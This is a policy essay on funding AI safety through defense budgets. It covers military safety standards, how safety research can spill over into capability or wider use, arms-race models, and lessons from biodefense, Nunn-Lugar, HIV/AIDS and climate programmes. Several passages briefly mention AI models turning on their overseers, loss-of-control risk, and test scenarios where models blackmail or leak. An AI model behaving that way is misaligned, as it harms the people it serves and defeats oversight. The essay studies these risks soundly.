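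Armed forces also have much more practice with dangerous machines than AI companies do. The American military first published MIL-STD-882, its system safety standard, in 1969, after a series of accidents with early missiles. The current version requires engineers to consider harm to the public as well as to soldiers. It also ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard, from best to worst: choosing a design without it, changing the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and using signs, procedures and training. For hazards that could kill someone, engineers should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone.

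AI companies do badly by this ranking. A usage policy is a written rule, which ranks at the bottom, and training a model to refuse is a safety device at best, because people keep finding ways around it. A military engineer could reasonably tell Anthropic that a contract clause is a poor way to prevent an accident. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons calls for designs that follow MIL-STD-882E, limit the consequences of failures, and use technology that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. It would be hard for today's large models to meet the last requirement, which gives the Pentagon a good reason of its own to pay for interpretability research.

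This practice is less settled for AI than for missiles. Slides from a 2023 conference of the defense industry group NDIA noted that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI, though a revision was under way. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023), presented at the same conference, discussed the revision together with the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian casualties. The armed forces know how to demand reliability, but Hegseth has told them to move quickly, and his board could apparently waive much of what the standard and the directive require because both are department policy.

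Greater reliability would also settle only one of Anthropic's two objections. Amodei opposed fully autonomous weapons partly because the models make too many mistakes, which research could eventually fix, and a military safety engineer might well have agreed with him. His objection to mass surveillance doesn't depend on mistakes. MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as unintentional harm, so a system that watches millions of people on an official's lawful order has had no mishap, and greater reliability would make the surveillance more effective.

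## When safety research makes AI more capable or more widely used

Capability spillover is the degree to which safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or more widely used. For example, a surveillance system works better if it makes fewer mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past engineering disasters, uses the same example to show that a more reliable component doesn't always make the whole system safer.

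Safety research can spill over in three ways. A safety technique can improve the model, people may be tempted to use a more reliable model where mistakes do more harm, and a test for a dangerous ability can help someone who wants that ability. Defense money makes some of these more likely than others.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a basic step that researchers had to take before studying harder alignment problems.

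OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. In *thoughts on the impact of rlhf research*, an online discussion from that period, a commenter guessed that ChatGPT had brought an extra $10 billion into AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano thought the free chat interface mattered more, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. He accepted that $10 billion might have added 2–5% to AI investment, which he guessed would bring AGI forward by a week or two. The commenter thought this money sped up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, which would bring AGI forward by three to ten weeks.

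The evidence didn't settle the argument. OpenAI had trained one model to imitate its own best-rated answers and the next one with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, but the two models may also have started from different data. The commenter cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as proof that a product without RLHF wasn't commercially viable, but he was relying on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

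RLHF is less central to the argument about speed today. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* credits recent advances mainly to training that teaches models to reason step by step and techniques that improve their answers while they run. Critics now worry more about who controls an obedient model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though in principle alignment doesn't have to. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, but opposes stopping the research because misaligned models are dangerous too.

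Defense funding probably doesn't make safety research much more likely to increase AI's capabilities or use. RLHF came from a company that had strong commercial reasons to use it, and a civilian fund that published a similar technique would also help AI companies. A classified program might even slow the technique's spread.

### Safer systems in more dangerous places

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that drivers became more aggressive after seat belt laws, and that this offset part of the belts' protection. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes this finding and a similar one about helmets in youth ice hockey. Drivers can take only so many extra risks, but an organization that trusts an AI system can use it far more often and give it new jobs.

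Suppose an army uses an AI system 1,000 times a year, and each use has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. It can expect ten accidents a year. Safety research then cuts the risk per use by 30%, and the army uses the system 50% more because it is safer. The army can now expect 10.5 accidents a year (10 × 0.7 × 1.5), which is 5% more than before, even though each use is less risky.

Total risk falls instead if use grows by less than 43%, or if the research cuts the risk per use by more than a third. In general, if the risk per use falls by a fraction *s*, total risk rises only when use grows by more than *s*/(1 − *s*).

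| Cut in risk per use | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

A large safety improvement therefore takes far more growth in use to cancel than a small one. Only growth that the research causes should count against it. If the army would have used the old system 1,400 times anyway, it would have had 14 accidents, and the research has prevented a quarter of them.

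The new jobs may also be more dangerous than the old ones. If the extra 500 uses are three times as risky as the rest, the army can expect 17.5 accidents instead of 10.5. But the system may replace soldiers who would have made more mistakes, in which case the extra use saves lives.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes two sources of loss-of-control risk. One is having a powerful model in the world, where the risk grows with the time the model spends in use, and the other is training a stronger model that nobody understands yet. More use increases only the first risk. The paper cites a worked example from Kokotajlo's nonprofit with a 75% chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff. If all of that danger came from models in use, a 30% cut in the hazard would lower the chance to 62%, but 50% more use would then raise it to 77%. The 30% is only an illustration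 because, according to the paper, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

Defense funding makes this kind of spillover more likely. DARPA expects AI Forge to speed up adoption, and Hegseth wants officials to base future funding partly on how much people use AI. A civilian agency may also want more AI in hospitals or power grids, where mistakes can kill, but it has no weapons to put AI in.

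### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

Rivalry can increase the offset because a country that holds back may lose. Suppose a country is behind in a technology race and will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys an unfinished weapon now, it has a 30% chance of winning and some chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. Winning is worth 0 points, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where *e* is again enmity.

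When enmity is 0.3, deploying a weapon is better for the country than waiting only if the risk of disaster is below about 13%. The country therefore doesn't deploy a weapon with a 20% risk. If researchers halve that risk, the country deploys the weapon, and everyone faces a new 10% chance of disaster. When enmity is 0.6, the country would accept any risk up to 45%, so it deploys the weapon either way, and the same research cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%.

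In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar result with a fuller model. Two countries gradually learn about a technology, with three levels of knowledge. At any time each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In an example with enmity of 0.3 and one country ahead, the countries behave as follows:

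| Chance of disaster each time a country deploys its most powerful version | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both deploy it at every stage |
| About 17–20% | The laggard waits and the leader deploys a weaker version, but both deploy the most powerful version if the laggard catches up |
| Above about 20% | Both wait, then deploy a weaker version if the laggard catches up |

Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both countries would stop holding back. Cuts below 16% would lower the overall risk. When the countries are more hostile to each other, they are more willing to deploy the most powerful version anyway, so safety research is more likely to help.

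The model assumes that both countries would rather lose than suffer a disaster, and that each knows how much the other has learned. Knowledge grows at a fixed rate however hard they try, and a country that reaches the highest level can deploy the technology without risk. Where several outcomes are possible, Stafford and colleagues assume the countries settle on the least dangerous one. The main result still holds with more than two countries, and also when no level of knowledge is completely safe.

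Stafford and colleagues apply the result to fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers had not fielded, partly for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest safety improvement might persuade governments to deploy the weapons while they were still dangerous. Stafford and colleagues don't want safety research to stop, but they suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their results until the improvement is large, or work on making a less powerful version safer.

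Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model, expects a milder effect. In its model, companies respond to a safety breakthrough by building more powerful systems, which usually cancels part of the safety benefit and can cancel all of it. Total risk rises only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins, a combination the group calls "highly unlikely to apply in practice." If companies are already pushing performance as far as they can, any safety improvement lowers the risk.

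Safety research therefore helps most reliably where people are most reckless. If framing AI safety as national security makes rivals more hostile, the race becomes more dangerous, but there is also less caution for safety research to reduce. Hegseth's strategy already puts speed first, so fear of accidents is probably not what limits the military's use of AI.

More recent models disagree about how much the fear of disaster restrains rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. By lowering the risk, safety research could then restart a race that had stopped. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, a catastrophe harms all the rivals alike, so its size cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy. If that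 is right, making the catastrophe less severe wouldn't hasten deployment. Giving the money to safety-conscious developers may not solve the problem, since *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that such subsidies don't reliably promote safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors.

### Tests that attackers can use

To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, testers need realistic targets, hacking tools and an automatic way to score each attempt. Someone who wants a better hacking model can train it to raise the same score. Testers also have to get the best possible performance out of a model, because a weaker result would understate the danger. The software they write for this could be useful to an attacker.

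Experts still value such tests highly. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists which areas of AI safety and security research were important and would advance with another $10 million. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities, and cyber tests ranked fifth overall. But only four people rated cyber tests, and the ranking didn't account for spillover.

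Deliberately building a dangerous model to study raises the same problem. In the RLHF discussion, a commenter objected that a realistic example of an AI turning on its overseers would need some of the abilities that make a future system dangerous, so researchers might advance those abilities by building it. Hammond's plan to train models larger than any company could afford would have taken this risk on a much bigger scale. (Biodefense has a similar difficulty, because research on how a germ might be used in an attack can also help an attacker.)

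Defense funding probably has its largest effect here. The NSA helps run the classified cyber tests, and as a spy agency it has an obvious use for a model that hacks well. A civilian institute has less use for one, though it might share its results with the NSA. Secrecy offers only partial protection, since a thief who copies a cyberweapon's code has the whole weapon. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have stolen and used American government cyberweapons.

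But intelligence agencies would develop ways to attack networks even without a safety program, and the people defending those networks need to know what AI can do. Safety research can also help defenders more directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that defensive AI is easier to use if it follows instructions, and that safeguards can limit attackers. The net effect depends largely on whether defenders get the test results in time to act on them, which is less likely if the results are classified.

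### Which safety work spills over most

Researchers can't easily measure how much a safety project improves a model's abilities, so they have mostly measured whether more capable models get better safety scores. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on around half of the safety tests it examined tracked general capability closely. These included tests of alignment, truthfulness, resistance to fixed attacks, and scalable oversight (supervising AI work that people struggle to check). Scores for bias and resistance to adaptive attacks depended much less on capability. More capable models did worse on tests of flattery and of knowledge useful for weapons.

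These correlations show where a developer could train a bigger model and report the result as safety progress. They aren't direct evidence that safety research makes models more capable, since a capable model may do well on a truthfulness test simply because it knows more facts.

Newer studies find a weaker and less consistent connection. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One test asks a model to judge whether records of other AI agents' behavior are unsafe. Overall accuracy on this test correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the ability to recognize harmless records correlated at only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would have received a higher official score than five of the 21 models with valid results. In fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge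 did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between general capability and safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some safety properties improve as models grow, some get worse, and many hardly change. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found that training aimed at safe behavior made AI agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from greater capability alone. A funder can therefore improve some kinds of safety without adding much capability.

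Some safety work makes models less capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that "unlearning", which suppresses a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, also removes some useful abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that rivals might share work on some ways of verifying what developers are doing, out of self-interest.

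The table combines these findings with the reasoning about how people would use each kind of research. Its entries are judgments, not measurements.

| Safety work | Likely effect on the model's abilities | Likely effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow people's intentions | Large | More customers, including some with bad intentions |
| Supervising work that people can't easily check | Large, because better feedback improves training | More automated research |
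| Resisting hostile instructions | Small | More agents on networks that enemies can reach |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Small, unless someone trains on them | Helps attackers and defenders |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | Negative | Could let a company release a model it would have held back |
| Verifying what other developers are doing | Little or none | Little |

### Should safety research be useful?

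Supporters of practical safety research reply that a technique protects nobody if developers won't use it. Companies adopted RLHF because it made their products better, but it is harder to persuade them to use a method that removes useful abilities from a model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back capability, because people can't make good use of a system they can't control. That would give companies a reason to adopt alignment research, but it also means the research could speed up their progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that tradeoff because it expects enormous benefits from AGI, which won't persuade people who would rather delay AGI.

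Christiano argues in his defense that safety researchers contribute only a small part of AI progress, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. The commenter who disagreed with him about ChatGPT put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so a billion-dollar safety program would be at most 0.5% of that. But this share may be misleading, because a single technique can contribute far more to progress than its budget suggests, and the dispute over RLHF is about whether it did.

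Supporters also say, probably correctly, that Congress wouldn't fund research with no practical value. But research can be valuable without making AI more capable. A test that stops the army from buying a faulty system saves money and perhaps lives. Companies already pay for some of the research that helps them sell their products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classified 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI (20%) as safety and reliability research, compared with 14% of academic papers. The corporate papers concentrated on alignment and testing, and few dealt with harms that appear after a model's release. Public money would probably add more if it funded research on those harms.

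## What happened when other dangers were funded as security threats

AI safety has received too little defense money for anyone to measure the effects, but governments have treated other dangers as security threats for decades. Bioterrorism, the Soviet nuclear arsenal, HIV/AIDS and climate change are useful comparisons. In each case it matters whether spending rose and stayed high, whether the security label changed what people worked on, and whether the program created a danger of its own.

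### Biodefense after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to two senators and several news organizations. Twenty-two people developed anthrax, and five died. The September 11 attacks had just happened, and Congress acted fast. Government Executive's *Efforts to prevent bioterror attacks intensify* (2002) reports that annual funding for the national stockpile of drugs and vaccines rose from $50 million to $644 million. In June 2002, President Bush signed a law providing $4.6 billion for defenses against bioterrorism.

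The table's figures are in millions of dollars by fiscal year and come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*.

| | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 | 2008 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal spending against biological weapons | 1,327 | 4,970 | 7,206 | 6,770 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 324 | 2,980 | 3,704 | 4,182 |
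| Defense Department | 734 | 1,046 | 1,246 | 1,690 |
| Research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the health department | 53 | 198 | 1,821 | 1,628 |
| Keeping states and terrorists from getting biological weapons | 40 | 76 | 115 | 201 |

Total spending nearly quadrupled in a year, and the 2008 request was about five times the 2001 figure. This is the best evidence that a security threat can raise a budget quickly. But the Defense Department's share fell from 55% to 25%, because most of the new money went to the health department. Advocates who use a security argument to seek money for AI safety therefore don't necessarily need to get it through the defense bill.

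NIH's biodefense research budget grew 34-fold in three years, far more than the tenfold increase that might strain AI safety research. NIH could spend the money because the country already had thousands of microbiologists who could switch to studying anthrax or plague. Some of the growth was also relabeling, since NIH had paid for much of its work on these germs from general microbiology funds before it had a separate biodefense budget.

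The high spending lasted for at least a decade, though it stopped growing. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) covers only civilian programs. Its total includes Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and treatments, which received its money in a few very large installments. Without BioShield, spending stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion a year from 2006 to 2013. Prices rose by about 16% over those years, so the money bought somewhat less by the end.

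Some parts of the budget did much worse. DARPA's biodefense program shrank from $172 million in 2002 to $19 million in 2013. Grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies were due to be 30% below their 2002 level in 2014, and a similar program for hospitals 46% below its 2006 level. Funding for laboratories and stockpiles had held up better than funding to prepare hospitals for an attack. The White House proposed a further 9% cut to health security programs in 2017, but Congress rejected many of the reductions, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018).

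### What biodefense did for ordinary public health

Of the $78.8 billion that Sell and Watson counted from 2001 through the 2014 request, $64.9 billion was for programs that also had goals beyond biodefense, such as basic research on infectious disease. A laboratory that can identify anthrax overnight, for example, can also identify salmonella. The history *Giants on Clay Feet* reports that many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment and hired staff after 2001, but it describes the surge in state and local spending as brief.

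The security label also changed what health workers and scientists did. In 2003 the government tried to vaccinate up to half a million health workers against smallpox, which no longer existed outside laboratories. Fewer than 40,000 agreed, and local health departments spent months on the campaign. In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists complained in an open letter to NIH's director that the emphasis on potential weapons was drawing research away from germs that mattered more to public health. NIH answered that biodefense money indirectly helped other research. This was partly true, because the money freed general funds that had once paid for anthrax studies.

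Prevention received less than 2% of biodefense funding from 2001 to 2008. This category included export controls and work with former Soviet weapons scientists, which might have stopped an attack. Some imbalance makes sense because vaccines cost more than inspections, but prevention's share had been about 3% before the anthrax letters. An equivalent AI program would spend heavily on recovering from accidents and very little on preventing them.

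Project BioShield's record is also mixed. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that it added 11 products to the national stockpile, but whether it succeeded is still much debated. In January 2010 a commission on weapons of mass destruction gave the federal government an "F" for its preparations against bioterrorism. Its co-chair, former senator Bob Graham, still saw little improvement that summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bioterrorism experts condemn a move to cut reserve money* (2010). Graham was lobbying for more money, which gave him a reason to sound pessimistic, but eight years of large budgets had evidently not persuaded him that the country was ready.

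### More laboratories, more people with access

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs operate at one of four levels of protection. The third level is for germs that can spread through the air and may kill. The fourth is for the worst germs, those with no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola in 2001 (it now has a vaccine). After the anthrax letters that year, officials said the country had too few laboratories at these two levels to develop new medicines, and Congress paid for more.

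In *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the number of level-four laboratories had risen from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. Nobody knew how many level-three laboratories existed. By the following year, 1,362 had registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*, but not every laboratory had to register. The anthrax letters sped up growth that had begun in the 1990s.

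Each agency built what it needed for its own mission, and none was responsible for deciding how many laboratories the country needed or assessing their combined risk. If each level-four laboratory had a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one accident in a decade would be about 40% with 5 laboratories and 78% with 15. The 1% is invented, but GAO's experts thought new laboratories with less experience would be more dangerous than old ones, which would make the increase steeper.

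Scientific American reported that Keith Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, told Congress in 2007 that "we are at greater risk today" of an epidemic because of the new laboratories and weak oversight. Texas A&M University had failed to tell the CDC that its workers had been exposed to dangerous germs, and a new CDC laboratory in Atlanta had lost power. So far, no American biodefense laboratory is known to have caused an epidemic. A fair judgment would also have to count the lives that biodefense medicines might save in a future outbreak, which nobody can estimate with confidence.

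The anthrax letters may have come from inside the US biodefense program. The Department of Justice investigated for seven years, and its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had mailed them alone. Genetic tests had traced the spores to a flask in his care, and he had worked unusual hours in the laboratory before each mailing. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury heard the evidence.

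There are good reasons for doubt. The FBI had earlier focused on another former researcher at the institute, Steven Hatfill, who turned out to be innocent. In 2011, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. Its review of the genetic work also discussed how hard it was to quantify the link between the letters and the flask. The Justice Department also relied on other evidence, but most of it was circumstantial.

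Even if the department accused the wrong man, the spores probably came from a research laboratory. They belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to the Army institute, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. Investigators believed Ivins feared that his life's work on anthrax vaccines would fail unless something unexpected happened. If the department was right, a researcher paid to protect the country carried out the attack that rescued his field.

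After 2001, laboratories began screening and monitoring staff who handled the most dangerous germs. By 2009 nobody had evaluated whether this worked, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*. An AI program that builds dangerous models for study would face the same risk from insiders, because every new site gives more people access to models worth stealing or misusing.

### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

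In November 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed spending up to $400 million of the Pentagon's budget (roughly $900 million at today's prices) to help the Soviets secure and destroy their nuclear and chemical weapons. Congress agreed, and the effort became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, usually called Nunn-Lugar.

The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8, over serious objections. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* says opponents called it foreign aid and wanted the Pentagon to spend the money on American forces. They also feared that if Americans paid to scrap the old Soviet weapons, Moscow could spend its own money on new ones. Supporters answered that a stolen warhead could end up anywhere, so the United States would be protecting itself. William Perry, later the defense secretary,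 called the program "defense by other means".

The program started slowly. The United States had to sign an agreement with each country before it could spend money there, and both sides were secretive and suspicious. For the first two years, Congress gave the program no new money and only let the Pentagon transfer funds from other accounts. The Pentagon spent little of the first $400 million in the year Congress allowed it.

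After that, the funding was steady. Congress authorized between $300 million and $523 million every year from 1992 to 2012, for a total of $8.8 billion. House Republicans attacked the program after they won a majority, and in 1996 Congress authorized $300 million of the $371 million that President Clinton had requested. The House also fought for years over a plant to destroy Russian chemical weapons. But the Energy and State Departments took over some of the work, and combined spending by the Defense, Energy and State Departments grew to about $1 billion a year.

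The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists what the program had achieved by May 2013:

| | Number at the start | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
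| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |

The program also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up every nuclear weapon they had inherited. An arms control treaty already required Russia to destroy many of its missiles and bombers, and it would have destroyed some without American help. But Russia was very poor in the 1990s, and without that help the weapons would probably have sat in badly guarded depots for longer.

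Some of the money did little good. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometers of fencing for Russian warhead depots, but the Russian defense ministry insisted on installing it itself and reportedly made little progress. For years, Russia also refused to let Americans inside the depots to install better equipment. The two governments agreed on some access in 2003.

The program's priorities changed as Washington's fears changed. After September 11, the Bush administration spent less on dismantling Russian missiles and bombers and more on keeping germs and chemicals from terrorists. By 2016, biological work made up nearly 60% of the Pentagon's request for the program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, and much of it took place in Africa and Southeast Asia. This was a reasonable response to new dangers, but it suggests that a defense program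 can keep its name and budget while its purpose changes. An AI program that began with a focus on loss of control could similarly shift its focus to Chinese hackers.

In Russia, cooperation ended because the Russian government no longer wanted it. In late 2012, President Obama celebrated the Nunn-Lugar program's twentieth anniversary and urged Russia to continue, but its government had already decided not to (RIA Novosti, *Obama Hails Disarmament Pact With Russia*, 2012). The main agreement expired in June 2013. In December 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Russian officials told their American counterparts that they would accept no more help with guarding nuclear material (Roll Call, *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics*, 2015). In *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, Dvorkin (2015) hoped that both countries would find the program's methods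 useful again in a calmer time.

Nunn-Lugar doesn't seem to have created much new danger. Its opponents were right that when aid frees up money in the recipient's own budget, that money is hard to track. Russia did later modernize its nuclear forces, but mostly after oil had made it richer. Some Ukrainians regret giving up a possible deterrent, though Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. The defense label did cause trouble in 2022, when Russia falsely claimed that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were making biological weapons. The laboratories studied and monitored diseases, but the claim was easier to spread because the Pentagon had paid for some of the work.

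### HIV/AIDS and climate change

In January 2000 the UN Security Council held its first debate on a health problem, the AIDS epidemic in Africa. That spring the Clinton administration declared the disease a threat to American national security. Officials and researchers warned that AIDS would deplete African armies and bring down governments. In July the Council passed a resolution that dealt mostly with peacekeepers.

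Spending soon rose sharply. In 2003 President Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS abroad, and by the end of the decade the United States was spending more than $6 billion a year. The American government credits the program with saving some 25 million lives. But the money came through foreign aid and health budgets, and Bush presented the plan mainly as "a work of mercy". Activists had campaigned for years, and the price of treating one patient had fallen from more than $10,000 a year to a few hundred dollars. The security debate may have helped get presidents' attention, but it probably wasn't the main reason spending rose.

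The political scientist Stefan Elbe warned in 2006 that the security label could harm the people it was meant to help. Governments might treat soldiers and officials first, or see people with HIV as a threat to contain. For the most part this didn't happen, perhaps because health agencies and charities ran the clinics. Predictions that armies and states would collapse also proved largely wrong, but by then the program's results justified it on other grounds. The funding lasted for more than two decades, until the Trump administration froze foreign aid in 2025 and disrupted clinics in many countries.

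Climate change has been described as a security threat since at least 2007, when Britain brought it to the UN Security Council and a group of retired American generals and admirals called it a "threat multiplier". Little defense money followed. For fiscal 2023 the Pentagon requested about $3.1 billion for climate-related work, or 0.4% of its budget, mostly to protect its own bases from floods and storms. In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included an estimated $370 billion for clean energy and climate over a decade. Its supporters talked mainly about jobs and energy bills.

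Calling climate change a security threat didn't protect the work on it from politics either. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on climate and security in 2021. In 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap". An official who has never accepted that something is a threat can drop the work on it as soon as he takes office, even if his predecessors called it one.

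### What separated the better outcomes from the worse

| | Did money rise? | Did it last? | What happened to priorities? | Did the program create new danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense | About fivefold in seven years | Yes overall, but local preparedness faded | Moved toward possible weapons and away from some common diseases | Yes, more laboratories and more people with access |
| Nunn-Lugar | From nothing to $400 million a year | Two decades in Russia, and longer elsewhere | Moved from missiles to terrorism and disease | Little |
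| HIV/AIDS | Enormously, mostly for other reasons | More than two decades | Early focus on soldiers, then treatment for everyone | Little |
| Climate change | Hardly at all in defense budgets | No | Protection of military bases | Little |

The histories of these four cases differ too much to establish what causes success. But they are evidence against the simplest theory, that civilian agencies use security money well and armed forces use it badly. The Pentagon ran most of Nunn-Lugar in its early years, and civilian agencies built many of the biodefense laboratories.

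A better explanation is that the programs handled dangerous things differently. Nunn-Lugar mostly destroyed them or locked them up, and a bomber cut into pieces needs no further supervision. Biodefense researchers had to work with live germs, so more research meant more places where germs could escape. AI safety includes both kinds of work. A project that helps companies guard their models resembles Nunn-Lugar, while one that trains hazardous models to study them is closer to a biosafety level 4 laboratory.

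Oversight also came earlier for American spending in Russia than for biodefense. Americans couldn't spend money in Russia until both governments had signed an agreement, and later they wanted to see the sites. These requirements slowed the work and left some weapons poorly guarded during the most dangerous years. In biodefense, the labs were built first. In 2014, after accidents at the CDC, GAO was still warning that nobody was in charge of the whole system, Safety+Health reported in *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

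The largest sums also followed events that nobody could ignore. People had died of anthrax, tanks had been in the streets of Moscow, and AIDS had killed millions. Climate change was as well documented as any of these, but its damage came gradually and people could always attribute it to ordinary weather. The AI incidents of 2026 have alarmed people but killed no one, which may be one reason CAISI still has $10 million a year.

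### Where AI differs

Nunn-Lugar dealt with weapons that belonged to governments. Once Moscow agreed, its generals had to hand over the missiles, and nobody lost a profitable business. The most powerful AI models belong to private companies that earn money by making them more capable and selling access to them. The US government could hardly pay a company to destroy its best model, and even if one company agreed, its competitors would try to take its customers.

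Project BioShield is a closer parallel, because it tried to get private companies to make vaccines they could sell to almost nobody but the government, which promised to buy them. The government could similarly promise to buy better tools for detecting deception in AI models. But most alignment techniques are useless unless a developer builds them into its own systems, whereas a vaccine works without the cooperation of whoever made the germ.

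Russia accepted American help under Nunn-Lugar largely because it was broke. China isn't, and would probably suspect a trap if the Pentagon offered to pay for safety work in its laboratories. American researchers could still give away their safety methods without inspectors or an umbrella agreement, as long as the methods aren't secret. Nunn-Lugar is at least a precedent for persuading Congress that an accident in a rival country would be a problem for the United States too.

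AI also lacks anything like the Nunn-Lugar scorecard, which showed senators that 926 missiles were gone. The Soviet Union had a finite number of missiles, most of them in known places, and it wasn't building a more powerful generation every few months. Nobody can say what fraction of the risk from AI a research program has removed, so the program would be harder to defend in a bad budget year.

The biodefense example is less worrying for AI in one respect, because AI is privately owned. The government tripled the number of level-four laboratories because few private companies had any reason to build one. AI companies already train dangerous models and will continue to, whether or not the government pays for safety research. A government laboratory that studied existing models would add one more place to guard. If it trained more powerful models than the companies had, it would create a new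 danger.

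## Ways to limit the hazards, and when the trade is worth making

After the anthrax letters, Congress paid for new biodefense laboratories before anyone was responsible for their combined risk. It could avoid repeating that mistake by writing conditions into the law that creates an AI safety program. The table lists six possible conditions and the downsides of each.

| Condition | Hazard it addresses | Cost in money | Cost in political support |
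|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian agency leads | Military priorities | A much larger CAISI | Less interest from the committees that write the defense bill |
| Research stays unclassified unless an official shows why it can't | Secrecy | A secure facility for the exceptions | Critics will say that China can read the results |
| Safety research has its own budget line | Managers moving money to capability work | Little, but the agency loses flexibility | Resistance from agency officials |
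| Outside experts with clearances review the work | Secrecy and undetected mistakes | Salaries and months of background checks | The president and the agency give up some control |
| Part of the money pays for research on verifying international agreements | A faster race | Tens of millions of dollars for hardware, plus staff | Probably little, until somebody proposes an agreement |
| The program has an end date | A program that outlives its purpose | Harder recruitment | Supporters have to win the vote again |

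### A civilian lead agency

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI into a civilian center that would stay in the Commerce Department, test models for dangerous abilities, and fund research on alignment and control. The center would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, or $490 million to $1.05 billion over five years.

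CAISI's director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of National Security Council committees. This would give the center a security agency's access to the president without having the Pentagon set its mission.

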